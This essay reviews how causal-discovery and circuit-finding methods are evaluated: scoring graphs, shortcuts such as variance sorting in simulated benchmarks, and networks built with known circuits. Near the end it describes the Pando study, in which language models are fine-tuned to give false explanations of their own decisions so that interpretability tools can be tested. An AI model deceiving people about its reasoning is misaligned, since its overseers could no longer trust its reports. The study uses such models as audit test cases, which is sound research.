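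GES can stop at a graph that no single change improves, even though another graph scores higher. Nazaret and Blei tested it on simulated data with 10,000 observations and found that it often returned too many edges, especially when the true graph was dense. The true graphs consistently scored higher than the ones GES returned, so the fault was in the search rather than in the score. Their variant, XGES, deletes an edge as soon as doing so would raise the score, instead of waiting for a separate deletion phase, and it recovered the true graphs more accurately.

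### Scoring a graph against the truth

When the true graph is known, the simplest scores count edges. Precision is the share of returned edges that are correct, and recall is the share of true edges that the algorithm found. Either score can include the direction of the edges or ignore it.

Structural Hamming distance (SHD) counts the pairs of variables on which two graphs differ, so each missing, extra or reversed edge adds 1 to the total.

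Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, argue that some of these mistakes matter much more than others. Their alternative, SID, counts the ordered pairs of variables for which the returned graph leads to a wrong prediction about an intervention. To predict how changing variable i affects variable j, it uses the arrows into i:

- If the graph has j as a direct cause of i, the prediction is that changing i has no effect on j.
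- Otherwise, the prediction is the association between i and j with the direct causes of i held constant.

One wrong graph of the fields has the three true edges plus an extra arrow from rain to growth, the kind of mistake GES tends to make. Another, which PC returned after missing a correlation, reverses the arrow between moisture and growth.

| Score | Extra edge, rain → growth | Reversed edge, growth → moisture |
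|---|---|---|
| Precision, counting direction | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Recall, counting direction | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| SHD | 1 | 1 |
| SID (out of 12) | 0 | 4 |

Because of the extra edge, anyone predicting the effects of growth will hold rain constant as well as moisture, which is unnecessary but doesn't bias the predictions.

The reversed edge causes four errors. The graph now shows growth as a cause of moisture, so it predicts that changing the moisture won't affect growth. It also shows no causes of growth, so growth's correlations with rain, irrigation and moisture are all mistaken for its effects on them. In Peters and Bühlmann's own five-variable example, the gap is 0 errors against 8.

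The graph with the reversed edge has no path from rain to growth, but SID still counts its prediction for that pair as correct. Rain has no causes in that graph, so the prediction is the correlation between rain and growth, which in this case equals the true effect. SID therefore measures how useful a graph is for one way of estimating effects, and a graph can score well without describing the right mechanism.

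The choice of score can reverse a ranking. Peters and Bühlmann ran several algorithms on simulated data with 40 variables and 100 observations. PC and GES each return an equivalence class of graphs, so the SID column gives the average for the best and worst graphs in the class.

| Method | SHD | SID (out of 1,560) |
|---|---|---|
| PC | 22.6 | 91.3 to 124.2 |
| GES | 45.4 | 58.9 to 65.9 |
| Random graph | 377.9 | 119.1 |

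PC has half the SHD of GES but gets considerably more predictions about interventions wrong. A low SHD is also easy to achieve when the true graph is sparse. These graphs had about 30 edges on average, so a method that always returned an empty graph would have had an SHD of about 30, lower than that of GES.

SID has the opposite weakness, because it never penalises extra edges as long as the graph contains all the true ones. That probably explains why random graphs, many of which are dense, scored about as well as the worst graphs in PC's classes. Peters and Bühlmann suggest reporting the difference in the number of edges alongside SID.

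All of these scores require a known true graph, so researchers have usually computed them on simulated data. Simulations can favour an algorithm for reasons that don't hold for other data. For example, in the same experiment, a method that assumed equal noise variances had the lowest SID, 37.2, on data generated with equal noise variances.

### What carries over to circuits

Some circuit methods closely resemble these algorithms, although they solve a different problem. Like PC, ACDC starts with the full graph, deletes edges that fail a test and never restores them. The results of both can depend on the order of the tests. Edge Pruning is closer to GES because both trade off fit against the number of edges.

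| | Causal discovery | Finding circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | Someone has already chosen and measured them | Heads, neurons, features or pieces of the weights, depending on the method |
| Possible connections | Unknown | Known from the architecture |
| Direction of an edge | Often the hardest question | Always from earlier components to later ones |
| Interventions | Often costly or impossible | Cheap and exact |
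| Noise | In nearly all data | None on a fixed prompt |
| When to leave out an edge | When the direct effect is zero | When the effect is too small to matter, by a standard someone has to set |

Markov equivalence mostly leaves the directions of edges uncertain, and in a neural network those directions are known. Even if they weren't, interventions would settle many cases. If someone waters a field and growth changes but rain doesn't, then moisture causes growth and doesn't cause rain. Of the three equivalent graphs, only rain → moisture → growth fits that result. *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes* (2011) extends GES to use data from experiments like this. A researcher studying a network can run as many interventions as they like, and repeating one on the same prompt gives the same result. Sampling error arises only because the results have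 to generalise from the tested prompts to others.

Circuit research lacks a definition of the right answer. In causal discovery, the true graph omits an edge when one variable has no direct effect on the other. Nearly every edge in GPT-2 small carries some signal, so by that standard the true graph would include nearly all of the network's 32,491 edges. A circuit includes only the edges that matter enough for one task. ACDC's threshold τ defines how large an effect must be to count, and testing more prompts can't determine what τ should be. PC, by contrast, uses its threshold to handle sampling error, which shrinks as the data grow.

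The assumptions still apply to neural networks, but in altered forms. A network has no hidden causes in principle, since a researcher can record every activation, but a chosen set of units can still leave out a cause. If two SAE features both depend on a part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, they may look directly connected when they aren't. Marks and colleagues use error nodes to keep that part in the graph.

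An assumption like causal faithfulness is probably harder to defend in neural networks than in nature. Testing one component at a time relies on such an assumption, namely that a component that matters will show an effect. But GPT-2 small has heads that work against the right answer and backup heads that take over when others fail. The cancellation and compensation they produce are part of how the model works and can't be dismissed as coincidences.

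For circuits, the counterpart of SHD is Jaccard overlap, which also treats all edges as equally important. The counterpart of SID would count the interventions on the full model whose results a circuit predicts wrongly. That score would need a penalty for circuit size, because a circuit that contained the whole network would get every prediction right.

### Which claims interventions can support

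*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* argues that easy interventions don't guarantee a unique answer. It recommends that researchers specify the quantity they want to know, the interventions they will use to measure it, and the explanations those interventions can't distinguish. These explanations form an equivalence class in a broader sense than Markov equivalence, because the class depends on which experiments researchers have run. The paper compares them to two iron filings, one magnetised, that seem identical until someone brings a magnet near them.

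The paper sorts claims using Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which has three levels:

- Association: a component's activity predicts the model's answer.
- Intervention: changing the component changes the answer, on average, over some set of prompts.
- Counterfactual: on this particular prompt, the answer would have been different if the component had been different.

Patching provides evidence for the second level. It can show that a set of heads is enough to shift the output under the conditions tested, but not that the set is necessary or that no other set would work, as with the OR gate described earlier. To call a circuit "the" circuit, a researcher has to say which alternatives were possible and rule them out.

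The paper treats necessity as a counterfactual claim and says that such claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for a claim about one component on one prompt. A researcher can run the same prompt through the same network with and without a head, whereas a doctor can't give the same patient both a drug and a placebo at the same moment. The paper is right that "without" needs a definition, since the result can depend on the type of ablation, but once researchers have chosen one, they can observe the result directly. It is harder to tell whether the result holds on other prompts and whether another mechanism would have done the same job.

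The paper examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. That figure depends on how literally one takes verbs such as "encodes", which may just be the field's usual way of talking.

### Assumptions that papers leave out

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) looked for identification assumptions, which are conditions that must hold for the evidence to support a particular causal conclusion. One example is the PC algorithm's assumption that there are no hidden common causes. For activation patching, they list three: the circuit includes every route that matters, patching doesn't switch on a normally inactive route, and the metric captures the behaviour in question.

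An audit published in May 2026 covered ten well-known papers on circuits, SAEs, causal abstraction and probing, including those that introduced ACDC and the IOI circuit. None had a section devoted to identification assumptions. Six discussed them in part and four didn't state any. Five papers used a score such as faithfulness or an ablation effect to support a causal claim without separately stating what the claim assumed, and three more did so with some caveats. The two that clearly separated the score from the claim's assumptions were both mainly critiques of existing methods.

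The audit is small, Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and only one person coded them. More than half of the papers also discuss their assumptions elsewhere, so the lack of a separate section is a weak criticism. A follow-up with two coders reported that none of 30 papers had such a section, but the coders read only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, so they couldn't have seen one. They also often disagreed about whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions (Cohen's kappa was 0.26).

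Lin and Liu also criticize the IOI paper too harshly when they say it never addressed the possibility of parallel routes. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads, which are a clear case of ablation activating another route.

Lin and Liu's main point is better supported than their counts. A circuit can do well on such a score even if the full model doesn't rely on it, as the three-edge IOI circuit did. They want any paper that makes a causal claim to list its assumptions, test at least one of them and explain what would change if they were false.

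Writing down each method's assumptions would make some disagreements much easier to diagnose. EAP and ACDC disagree about the OR gate because EAP assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate, while ACDC assumes that an edge is dispensable if removing it leaves the output intact. A researcher who knew both assumptions could see that neither circuit is evidence against the other.

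## Why did simulated data mislead causal discovery?

Researchers mostly test causal discovery algorithms on simulated data, where they know the true graph. They usually draw a random graph, give each arrow a random weight, and compute each variable as the weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise. Starting in 2018, a new family of algorithms did remarkably well on such tests. In *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) traced much of this success to a side effect of simulating data this way.

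NOTEARS is the best known of these algorithms. It adjusts a weight for every possible edge at once, whereas GES changes one edge at a time. NOTEARS predicts each variable from its supposed causes and minimises the squared error summed over all variables, under a constraint that rules out loops. GOLEM is similar but maximises the likelihood of the data under Gaussian noise. Its GOLEM-EV version assumes that every variable's noise has the same variance, while GOLEM-NV lets the variances differ.

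### Variance grows along the arrows

Suppose A causes B with weight w, and each has its own independent noise:

A = noise_A

B = w × A + noise_B

The variance of B is w² × Var(noise_A) + Var(noise_B). B therefore varies more than A whenever:

(1 − w²) × Var(noise_A) < Var(noise_B)

B always has a higher variance than A if w is 1 or more in absolute value. It also does for smaller weights, unless B's noise is much weaker than A's. Benchmarks often draw weights between 0.5 and 2 in absolute value, and noise standard deviations from the same range. Reisach and colleagues calculate that, with these settings, B has the higher variance more than 93% of the time. In larger graphs, variables also inherit variance from more distant causes, so variance tends to grow along the arrows.

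An algorithm that minimises squared error can use this to find the direction of an arrow. Let w and both noise variances equal 1, so that A has a variance of 1 and B has a variance of 2. The graph A → B leaves an error of 1 in A, which has no causes to predict it, and 1 in B, for a total of 2. The graph B → A leaves an error of 2 in B and 0.5 in A, for a total of 2.5, so the algorithm chooses A → B, which is correct.

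If someone records A in millimetres instead of centimetres, its values become ten times larger and its variance rises to 100. The error is now 100 + 1 = 101 for A → B and 2 + 50 = 52 for B → A, so the algorithm picks the wrong graph. Reisach and colleagues prove that, for two variables, the squared error is always lower for the arrow from the lower-variance variable to the higher-variance one.

This isn't a mistake if all the noise variances are equal, but researchers working with real data rarely know whether that holds in their units. Even when a cause and its effect are measured in the same units, the effect can vary less than the cause. For example, darts players who stand further from the board throw less accurately, but the distance they miss by may vary much less than their distance from the board.

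### Sorting by variance

Reisach and colleagues measure this pattern with varsortability, the share of directed paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. A path between variables with equal variance counts as half. For example, a graph with the arrows A → B, B → C and A → C has four directed paths: A → B, B → C, A → C and A → B → C. If the variances of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 3, every path except A → B leads to a higher variance, so the varsortability is 3/4.

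A value of 1 means that sorting the variables by variance puts every cause before its effects, and 0.5 means that it does no better than chance.

They then built a deliberately crude algorithm, sortnregress, to see how far this pattern alone could go:

1. Sort the variables from lowest to highest variance.
2. Regress each variable on all those before it, using a method that sets weak coefficients to zero. Draw an arrow for each coefficient that remains.

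In the field example from the previous section, rain and irrigation have a variance of 1, moisture has 3 and growth has 4, so the varsortability is 1. Sortnregress returns the true graph, because rain and irrigation both help predict moisture, and only moisture is needed to predict growth. But if someone records growth in units ten times as large, its variance falls to 0.04. Sortnregress then puts growth first and returns a graph in which growth causes rain.

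### What happened when the researchers rescaled the data

The main experiments used random graphs with 10, 30 or 50 variables, 1,000 samples per dataset and ten repetitions of each setting. Reisach and colleagues ran every algorithm on the raw data and again after standardising it, which means rescaling each variable to mean 0 and variance 1. This makes all the variances equal, so varsortability becomes 0.5.

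On the raw data, where varsortability averaged above 0.94, NOTEARS and GOLEM-EV did extremely well, but sortnregress matched them. On the standardised data, NOTEARS and GOLEM-EV did far worse, and sortnregress did no better than regression with the variables in random order. NOTEARS and GOLEM also failed to recover the right Markov equivalence class, so their errors went beyond the arrow directions that observations can't determine. A simple greedy search that minimised squared error showed the same drop, which suggests the problem was the error measure, not the new style of optimisation.

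GOLEM-NV, by contrast, improved after standardisation, as Reisach and colleagues had predicted from its early optimisation steps. On raw data, the early steps of GOLEM-EV tend to strengthen arrows into high-variance variables, which usually point the right way in these simulations. GOLEM-NV divides each variable's error by its size, so its first step favours arrows into low-variance variables, which usually point the wrong way. This explanation assumes that the early steps largely decide the final graph, which is still a conjecture.

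The pattern also appears when causes have nonlinear effects. For one set of sparse nonlinear graphs, Reisach and colleagues drew an arrow from each variable to every variable with a higher variance. This gave an average SID of 7.7, compared with 27.9 for a random order.

Real data may not have this pattern. In a well-known dataset with 853 measurements of 11 proteins, varsortability averaged only 0.57, and most algorithms did about as well as a random order or a graph with no edges. This is a single small dataset, but it gives little reason to expect the results on simulated data to hold on real data.

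### Why PC and GES were not affected

PC tests correlations, which don't depend on units. Multiplying growth by ten leaves every correlation unchanged, so PC returns the same graph.

GES scores an edge by the ratio of the unexplained variance before and after adding it. Multiplying growth by ten multiplies both variances by 100, so the ratio stays the same. GES also gives every graph in an equivalence class the same score, so it can't use variance to choose between A → B and B → A.

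PC and GES therefore did not use information that NOTEARS and GOLEM-EV could use. This made PC and GES look worse in benchmarks on raw data, although ignoring units is an advantage on most real data.

### Rescaling leaves other clues

Standardising seems like an easy fix, but it changes only the variances and leaves the correlations as they were. Consider a chain X1 → X2 → X3 → X4 in which every weight and noise variance is 1. The variances are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each variable adds the same amount of noise to a larger inherited signal, so the correlations between neighbours rise along the chain:

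| | X1 and X2 | X2 and X3 | X3 and X4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.87 |

The reversed chain is in the same Markov equivalence class. Reisach and colleagues chose between the two chains by guessing that the arrows point in the direction of increasing correlation. On standardised data with typical random weights, this guess was right 73% of the time for chains of three variables and 97% for chains of ten.

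Reisach, Tami and colleagues (2023), in *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order in Additive Noise Models*, turned this clue into a general method. They regress each variable on all the others and record R², the share of its variance that the others explain:

R² = 1 − (unexplained variance / total variance)

R²-sortability is calculated like varsortability, but with R² in place of variance. In the field example, R² is 0.50 for both rain and irrigation, 0.83 for moisture and 0.75 for growth. Four of the five directed paths lead to a higher R², so the R²-sortability is 0.8 whatever the units.

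The choice of weights largely determines how strong the pattern is. If the logarithm of the weights' absolute values is positive on average, R² approaches 1 as the chain gets longer, so the variables at the end of a long chain are almost completely determined by their causes. Weights drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 2 meet this condition, since their average logarithm is about 0.16.

R²-SortnRegress, an algorithm that sorts variables by R² instead of variance, beat PC and did at least as well as a fast version of GES on standardised simulations with 20 variables when R²-sortability was close to 1. It was much less useful on the protein data, even though R²-sortability was fairly high at 0.82. Its average SID was 48.1, which was worse than PC's 43.7 but better than the 53 for a graph with no edges.

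### Changing how the data is generated

In *Standardizing Structural Causal Models*, Ormaniec, Sussex and colleagues (2024) standardise each variable during the simulation, before it affects the next one. Every variable in the chain above then passes on a signal with a variance of 1, and all three correlations are 0.71, so they no longer indicate which way the chain runs.

They also prove a more general result for graphs in which at most one route connects any two variables. Suppose the noise variances are equal and every weight is greater than 1 in absolute value. If researchers standardise the data only at the end, someone who knows these facts can work out nearly all the arrow directions that the equivalence class leaves open. With internal standardisation and Gaussian noise, knowing these facts doesn't help, because every graph in the class can produce exactly the same data.

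Their experiments also complicate the original explanation of why NOTEARS failed. It did better on internally standardised data than on data standardised at the end, although the variables' variances carry no information in either case. This is probably because standardising at the end makes the noise variances very unequal, and NOTEARS works best when they are equal. In the chain, standardising at the end changes the noise variances from all 1s to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, while internal standardisation changes them to 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/2. So the drop that Reisach and colleagues saw probably came partly from breaking one of NOTEARS's assumptions and partly from removing a shortcut.

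PC and GES also did better on internally standardised data, especially with many variables. Changing the units doesn't affect either algorithm, but the nearly deterministic relationships that ordinary simulations produce had hurt their performance.

Herman, Wahl and colleagues (2025), in *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation*, found that internal standardisation still leaves a clue to the direction of the arrows, because R² tends to fall along them in denser graphs. They argue that we should expect a mild tendency of this kind in real data, so an R²-sortability of exactly 0.5 may be the wrong target. They propose drawing the weights and noise so that units don't matter, effects can be arbitrarily strong or weak, and the strength of a link doesn't depend on distant parts of the graph.

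There is little real data to check such proposals against. Herman and colleagues cite two real time series with known causes, one of river flows and one from a laboratory device, whose sortability patterns were at opposite extremes.

### Should researchers keep using synthetic data?

Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should not give up on simulations despite these problems. Real datasets with known causes are scarce because experiments are often expensive or unethical, and expert knowledge is limited and can be subjective. No real dataset can show what would have happened to the same person under a different treatment. In a simulation, researchers know the true answer and can break one assumption at a time to see which methods still work.

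Poinsot and colleagues accept much of the criticism of current practice. Researchers often design simulations to test their own methods, and their choices can unintentionally favour those methods. A simulation also contains only the features its designers know how to model. Many simulations are very simple, and most satisfy every assumption of the method under test.

Fitting a simulator to real data doesn't necessarily help. RealCause trains a generative model on real data and then produces new datasets with a chosen causal effect. Poinsot and colleagues tested it on a standard benchmark for estimating the effect of a treatment. They reproduced its published error of 0.17 on a true effect of 4.02. With 20 different random seeds, the average error was 0.38 and the largest was 1.77. When they kept one seed and used 100 versions of the dataset, the average was 0.95 and the largest was 9.45.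 A method that ranked first in one run could rank among the worst in another. The experiment tested effect estimation, not graph discovery, but a benchmark for graphs could have the same problem if its creators fit a simulator to real data only once.

### CausalArena

A newer problem is that some causal discovery methods are themselves trained on simulated data. They learn to predict graphs from large numbers of simulated examples, so a good score may partly reflect a resemblance between the benchmark and the training data. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArena*, published a benchmark with this in mind. It contains 1,200 simulated systems of three kinds:

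- 1,000 synthetic systems with 10 to 100 variables and many types of graph, effect and noise
- 100 operational systems based on processes such as how households respond to wildfire smoke
- 100 systems built around scientific formulas, such as the one for converting air pressure to its sea-level value

Li and colleagues standardised all the data and compared 18 methods. One was a control that puts the variables in random order and then runs a regression. The researchers have released half of the systems and are holding back the rest for later tests.

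The table gives selected F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for tests with 1,000 observations and no interventions. A perfect score is 1. GIES extends GES so that it can also use data from experiments.

| Method | Synthetic | Operational | Formula-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause (pretrained) | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| TabCausal (pretrained) | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| GIES | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
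| CDFM (pretrained) | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| PC | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| NOTEARS | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Random order | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

NOTEARS scored the same as the random control on the synthetic systems and lower on the other two kinds. Its SHD on the synthetic systems was less than half the control's (104 against 218), probably because the control returns many more false edges. Still, these results are much worse than its results on raw data.

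FoundCause had the highest F1 on all three kinds of system, even though CausalArena comes from the team that developed TabCausal. FoundCause's lead doesn't seem to come from being tested on data like its training data. Li and colleagues checked which types of graph, effect and noise each pretrained method's documentation listed as training data. FoundCause scored about 60% higher than the average of four search methods, including PC and GIES, on both the listed and the unlisted types.

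The ranking changed on 13 real datasets. CDFM came first with an F1 of 0.39, followed by TabCausal with 0.34, while FoundCause fell to 0.21. The reference graphs for these datasets come from experts or experiments, and errors in them could partly explain a low score. Even so, choosing a method for real data because it came first on simulated data would be risky.

### Testing for shortcuts

Before relying on a benchmark, researchers should show that a method can't do well on it while ignoring what the benchmark is meant to measure. Sorting by variance relies only on an accident of the simulation. If it matches the best algorithms, the benchmark can't show whether those algorithms do anything better.

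A random control isn't enough, because beating it only shows that a method is better than guessing. Sortnregress would do that easily on raw data by exploiting variance, so each suspected shortcut needs its own control. CausalArena standardises the data, which removes the variance shortcut but doesn't affect R². Reisach and colleagues recommended in 2023 that benchmarks report R²-SortnRegress as a baseline, but CausalArena's 18 methods don't include it.

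This gap matters most for pretrained methods, which could learn such patterns without anyone noticing. Ormaniec and colleagues saw signs of this in AVICI, which did worse when they removed the R² pattern from the data. FoundCause's drop on real data could have a similar cause, but it is hard to tell without the control.

The same test would be useful for circuits. Suppose researchers build a network with a known circuit and ACDC finds it. If picking the components with the largest weights also finds it, ACDC's success is weak evidence that it can identify the components that perform a task.

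## Can networks with known circuits show which method is right?

Researchers have often tested circuit-finding methods against circuits that people found by hand, such as the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. But the hand-found circuits may be wrong. The IOI circuit, for example, leaves out GPT-2 small's first MLP. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) replaced this MLP's output with its output on another sentence, and the model's answer changed 99.9% of the time.

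Researchers build or train a known-circuit model to carry out a circuit they chose in advance, so when two methods disagree about the model, we can check both against that circuit. The method that does better on this test may not do better on an ordinary model, as happened with varsortability in causal discovery.

### Compiling a program into weights

Tracr, a tool from 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to things that attention heads and MLPs can do. For example, one program reports what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". It can do this in two steps:

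1. An MLP marks each token with 1 if it is "x" and 0 if it isn't.
2. An attention head averages the marks up to the current position.

For the input "x a x", the marks are 1, 0 and 1, and the outputs are 1, 0.5 and 0.67. Tracr assigns each step to a particular component, so the circuit is known exactly.

The resulting networks are very unlike trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they have no features in superposition. A method could do well on them just by ignoring the components that are full of zeros.

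### Training a network to follow a circuit

To get more realistic networks, Gupta and colleagues trained new ones to carry out Tracr's circuits. They built on an existing technique, interchange intervention training, in which the researcher assigns each step of the circuit to a component of the new network, then overwrites that step in both networks with its value from another input. Training pushes the new network to give the same output as the Tracr network.

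This leaves the other components free to interfere. Suppose the circuit computes 3x + 2 in a single step, assigned to component A, and the trained network's output is A + B + C, where:

A = 3x + 2, B = x, C = −x

B and C cancel, so the output is right for every x, even when A is overwritten. But if x is 1 and B takes its value from a run where x was 4, the output is 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 instead of 5. B affects the output even though the circuit leaves it out.

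Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) also overwrites components outside the circuit, and penalises the network if the output changes. Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main models until all the swaps they tested on validation data gave the right result.

The weights of these networks look much more ordinary than Tracr's. For the program that counts "x", the KL divergence between one layer's weight distribution and that of a normally trained network was 0.16, against 6.87 for Tracr. The circuits also seem harder to find, since ACDC's edge scores were at least as high on the Tracr version in all but five cases.

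InterpBench contains 86 of these models, but many are similar. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) excluded 48 as duplicates because they had the same circuits as eight others. Many of the programs just apply one function to every token, such as squaring it or taking its sine. Training also often fails. When Tan and colleagues tried it on 30 more programs, 21 of the trained networks didn't reproduce their program's behaviour, and only eight of the 30 were usable. The benchmark therefore favours circuits that are easy to train into a network, which may also be easier to find.

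### How the edge-search methods rank

Gupta and colleagues ran five methods on the 16 main models. Two were versions of Subnetwork Probing (SP), which learns a mask for each component or each edge, much like Edge Pruning. The researchers scored each method by edge AUROC, the chance that the method ranks a random edge in the true circuit above a random edge outside it. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

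The table compares ACDC with each of the other four methods. The middle column is the chance that a randomly chosen ACDC score beats a randomly chosen score of the other method, counting a tie as half a win.

| Method | Chance that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.099 |
| SP on edges | 0.54 | 0.028 |
| SP on components | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |

EAP was clearly the worst, and ACDC and EAP-IG were too close to separate. Gupta and colleagues describe ACDC as significantly better than both versions of SP. Its advantage over the edge version is statistically significant but tiny.

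EAP's low score may be due more to these networks than to EAP itself. The networks' gradients were very small, possibly because training continued until there was almost no error left. This may have hurt EAP and SP, which both rely on gradients. EAP-IG also relies on gradients, but it averages them along a path, which seems to have avoided the problem.

### Could a simple rule do as well?

No one seems to have published a test on InterpBench of the simplest control, ranking components by the size of their weights. Gupta and colleagues didn't include it among the five methods they compared, and Tan and colleagues reran the same five as their baselines.

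Ranking components by how much their output varies might do even better. SIIT penalises components outside the circuit if swapping in their value from another input changes the model's output. The easiest way to avoid the penalty is to have the same value on every input, and Gupta and colleagues say that the training does push these components towards being constant. The ranking might therefore find much of the circuit without testing what any component does.

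*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced CircuitLasso, which predicts each component's activations from those of earlier components using a regression that sets weak coefficients to zero. It uses no interventions or gradients, but by SHD its circuits were about as close to the true ones as EAP-IG's. This could mean that observing a network is enough to find its circuit, although CircuitLasso may also benefit from the way SIIT treats everything outside the circuit, because a regression can't give any weight to a component that never varies.

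The other result comes from Tan and colleagues, who trained a neural network to recognise circuit edges. It learned from 25 models with known circuits and then scored the edges of 16 others, with a median AUROC of 0.946. The median was still 0.926 without information from neighbouring edges. The circuit edges in these purpose-built models therefore share recognisable properties, but nobody knows whether those in ordinary models have them too.

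### Is the planted circuit the only one?

SIIT shows that components outside the circuit don't matter when they are swapped individually. For the 16 main models, training overwrote only one such component at a time, so the others could learn to compensate. Gupta and colleagues later changed the procedure to overwrite a random half of these components together to discourage such compensation.

Gupta and colleagues also tested the main models by replacing everything outside the circuit with its average value at once. This would change nothing if those components were constant, but accuracy fell on the classification tasks, ranging from 63% to 100% depending on the task. On the program that counts "x", no answers stayed within 0.05 of the right value, though 84% were within 0.25. They point out that replacing so many values at once can push a network into states it never normally reaches. Some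 of these components may also matter in combination.

Setting components to zero caused more problems. In a model that compares the number of opening and closing brackets, zeroing a typical component outside the circuit changed 75% of the outputs. SIIT allows these components to supply a constant signal that the rest of the network needs, and zeroing them removes that signal.

This affects which methods can score well. The answer key lists the components that matter when their values are replaced with values from another input, and ACDC uses the same kind of swap to choose its circuit. DiscoGP looks for a circuit that works when everything else is set to zero, so it would have to keep components that supply a necessary constant. The benchmark would count those components as mistakes, even though neither method would be wrong about the network. The same issue affects scores for whole circuits.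 *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports that, on InterpBench, circuit faithfulness is sometimes higher for the worse of two equal-sized circuits.

The answer key also doesn't cover anything smaller than an attention head. SIIT doesn't control whether a head does its job through its queries and keys or through its values, so the benchmark can't settle a disagreement about which of these a head uses.

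### A language model with known neurons

InterpBench models each perform one small task and have few features, so they are too simple to test SAEs and transcoders. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) instead uses a five-layer language model trained on children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can contribute at any position. The MLP's output is therefore a sum of eight vectors from a known set, one for each active neuron.

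These neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. Descriptions written by a language model predicted when a neuron would be active with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

Korznikov and colleagues used the model to compare an SAE with a transcoder. Both had 8,192 features, of which eight could be active at once. The SAE broke down the MLP's output, while the transcoder predicted that output from the MLP's input. The researchers then matched each neuron's true output vector with the most similar vector that each method had learned.

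| | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine similarity to the true vectors | 0.709 | 0.465 |
| Normalised squared error | 0.010 | 0.038 |

The transcoder's similarity was 52.6% higher and its error was 3.8 times lower, but it didn't fully recover the neurons. Its cosine similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. Random vectors would score roughly 0.24, because each neuron is matched with the best of 8,192 candidates.

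The comparison obviously favors the transcoder. The MLP reads its input with one matrix, keeps the eight largest values and writes its output with another. A transcoder has the same form, so it could in principle copy the MLP exactly.

Korznikov and colleagues reply that the model suits SAEs too, since its output is a sum of a few fixed vectors. They also trained transcoders that did not match the MLP exactly, because they kept 4 or 16 features or selected features by a different rule. The transcoder's similarity was still at least 1.5 times the SAE's in every case.

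This answers only part of the objection. The altered transcoders still have one wide layer with few active features, like the MLP. An SAE could store the right vectors, but it also has to work out from their sum which eight are present. Many of the 8,192 vectors overlap because the space has only 256 dimensions. Shi and colleagues explain that whether overlapping features can be read back depends on the type of decoder, and an SAE uses a very simple one. The transcoder avoids this step because it gets the same input as the MLP.

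A fairer test may already be available. Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one. Each of its neurons mixes about 150 of the sparse MLP's neurons, which is much closer to what happens in a normal language model. They used it to study superposition, but running both methods on it would show whether the transcoder still does better when its form no longer matches the network's.

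### Parameter decomposition on toy models

Researchers have tested parameter decomposition on even smaller networks. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, compared their method (SPD) with the earlier attribution-based version (APD). One network compresses five inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs them:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the matrix W matters only when its input is active, so the five columns should be five separate mechanisms. SPD's components pointed in the same directions as the columns (average cosine similarity 1.000) and were 99.3% as long. APD's were only about 90% as long.

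The researchers then added a matrix in the middle that leaves the two numbers unchanged. SPD found the five columns plus two components for the new matrix, as expected. APD didn't find the right mechanisms.

In the most interesting case, APD and SPD disagreed and the correct answer wasn't known. A network with 50 neurons had to compute x + ReLU(x) for 100 inputs. Both methods split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 mechanisms, one per input. For the matrix leading out, APD again found about one per input, but SPD found a single mechanism that uses the whole matrix.

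Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey were originally unsure which of these was true. They now favour SPD's answer because it reproduces the network's computation more cleanly, and they attribute APD's answer to a poor choice for the number of components allowed to be active. These arguments are reasonable, but they rely on the decomposition to decide what the true mechanism is. SPD also splits the matrix into roughly one piece per input if its penalty on important components is too strong, although it then reproduces the network's outputs less well. The toy models with clear answers are good evidence that SPD improves on APD. The 50-neuron network can't add much until someone establishes its mechanism in another way.

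### Language models with known decision rules

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) worked with a full-sized language model, but they know less about what happens inside it. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, each to follow a different decision rule. For example, a model might get ten facts about a car and have to say whether to buy it, using a rule that depends on one to four of them.

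Some models learned to explain their decisions correctly, some learned to give a false explanation, and some learned only to answer yes or no. These differences matter because a tool isn't much use if the auditor could just ask the model how it decides.

To test a tool, Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 ten of a model's decisions and the tool's output, and asked it to work out the rule behind the decisions. GPT-4.1 then used that rule to predict 90 other decisions. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

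| Information added to the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
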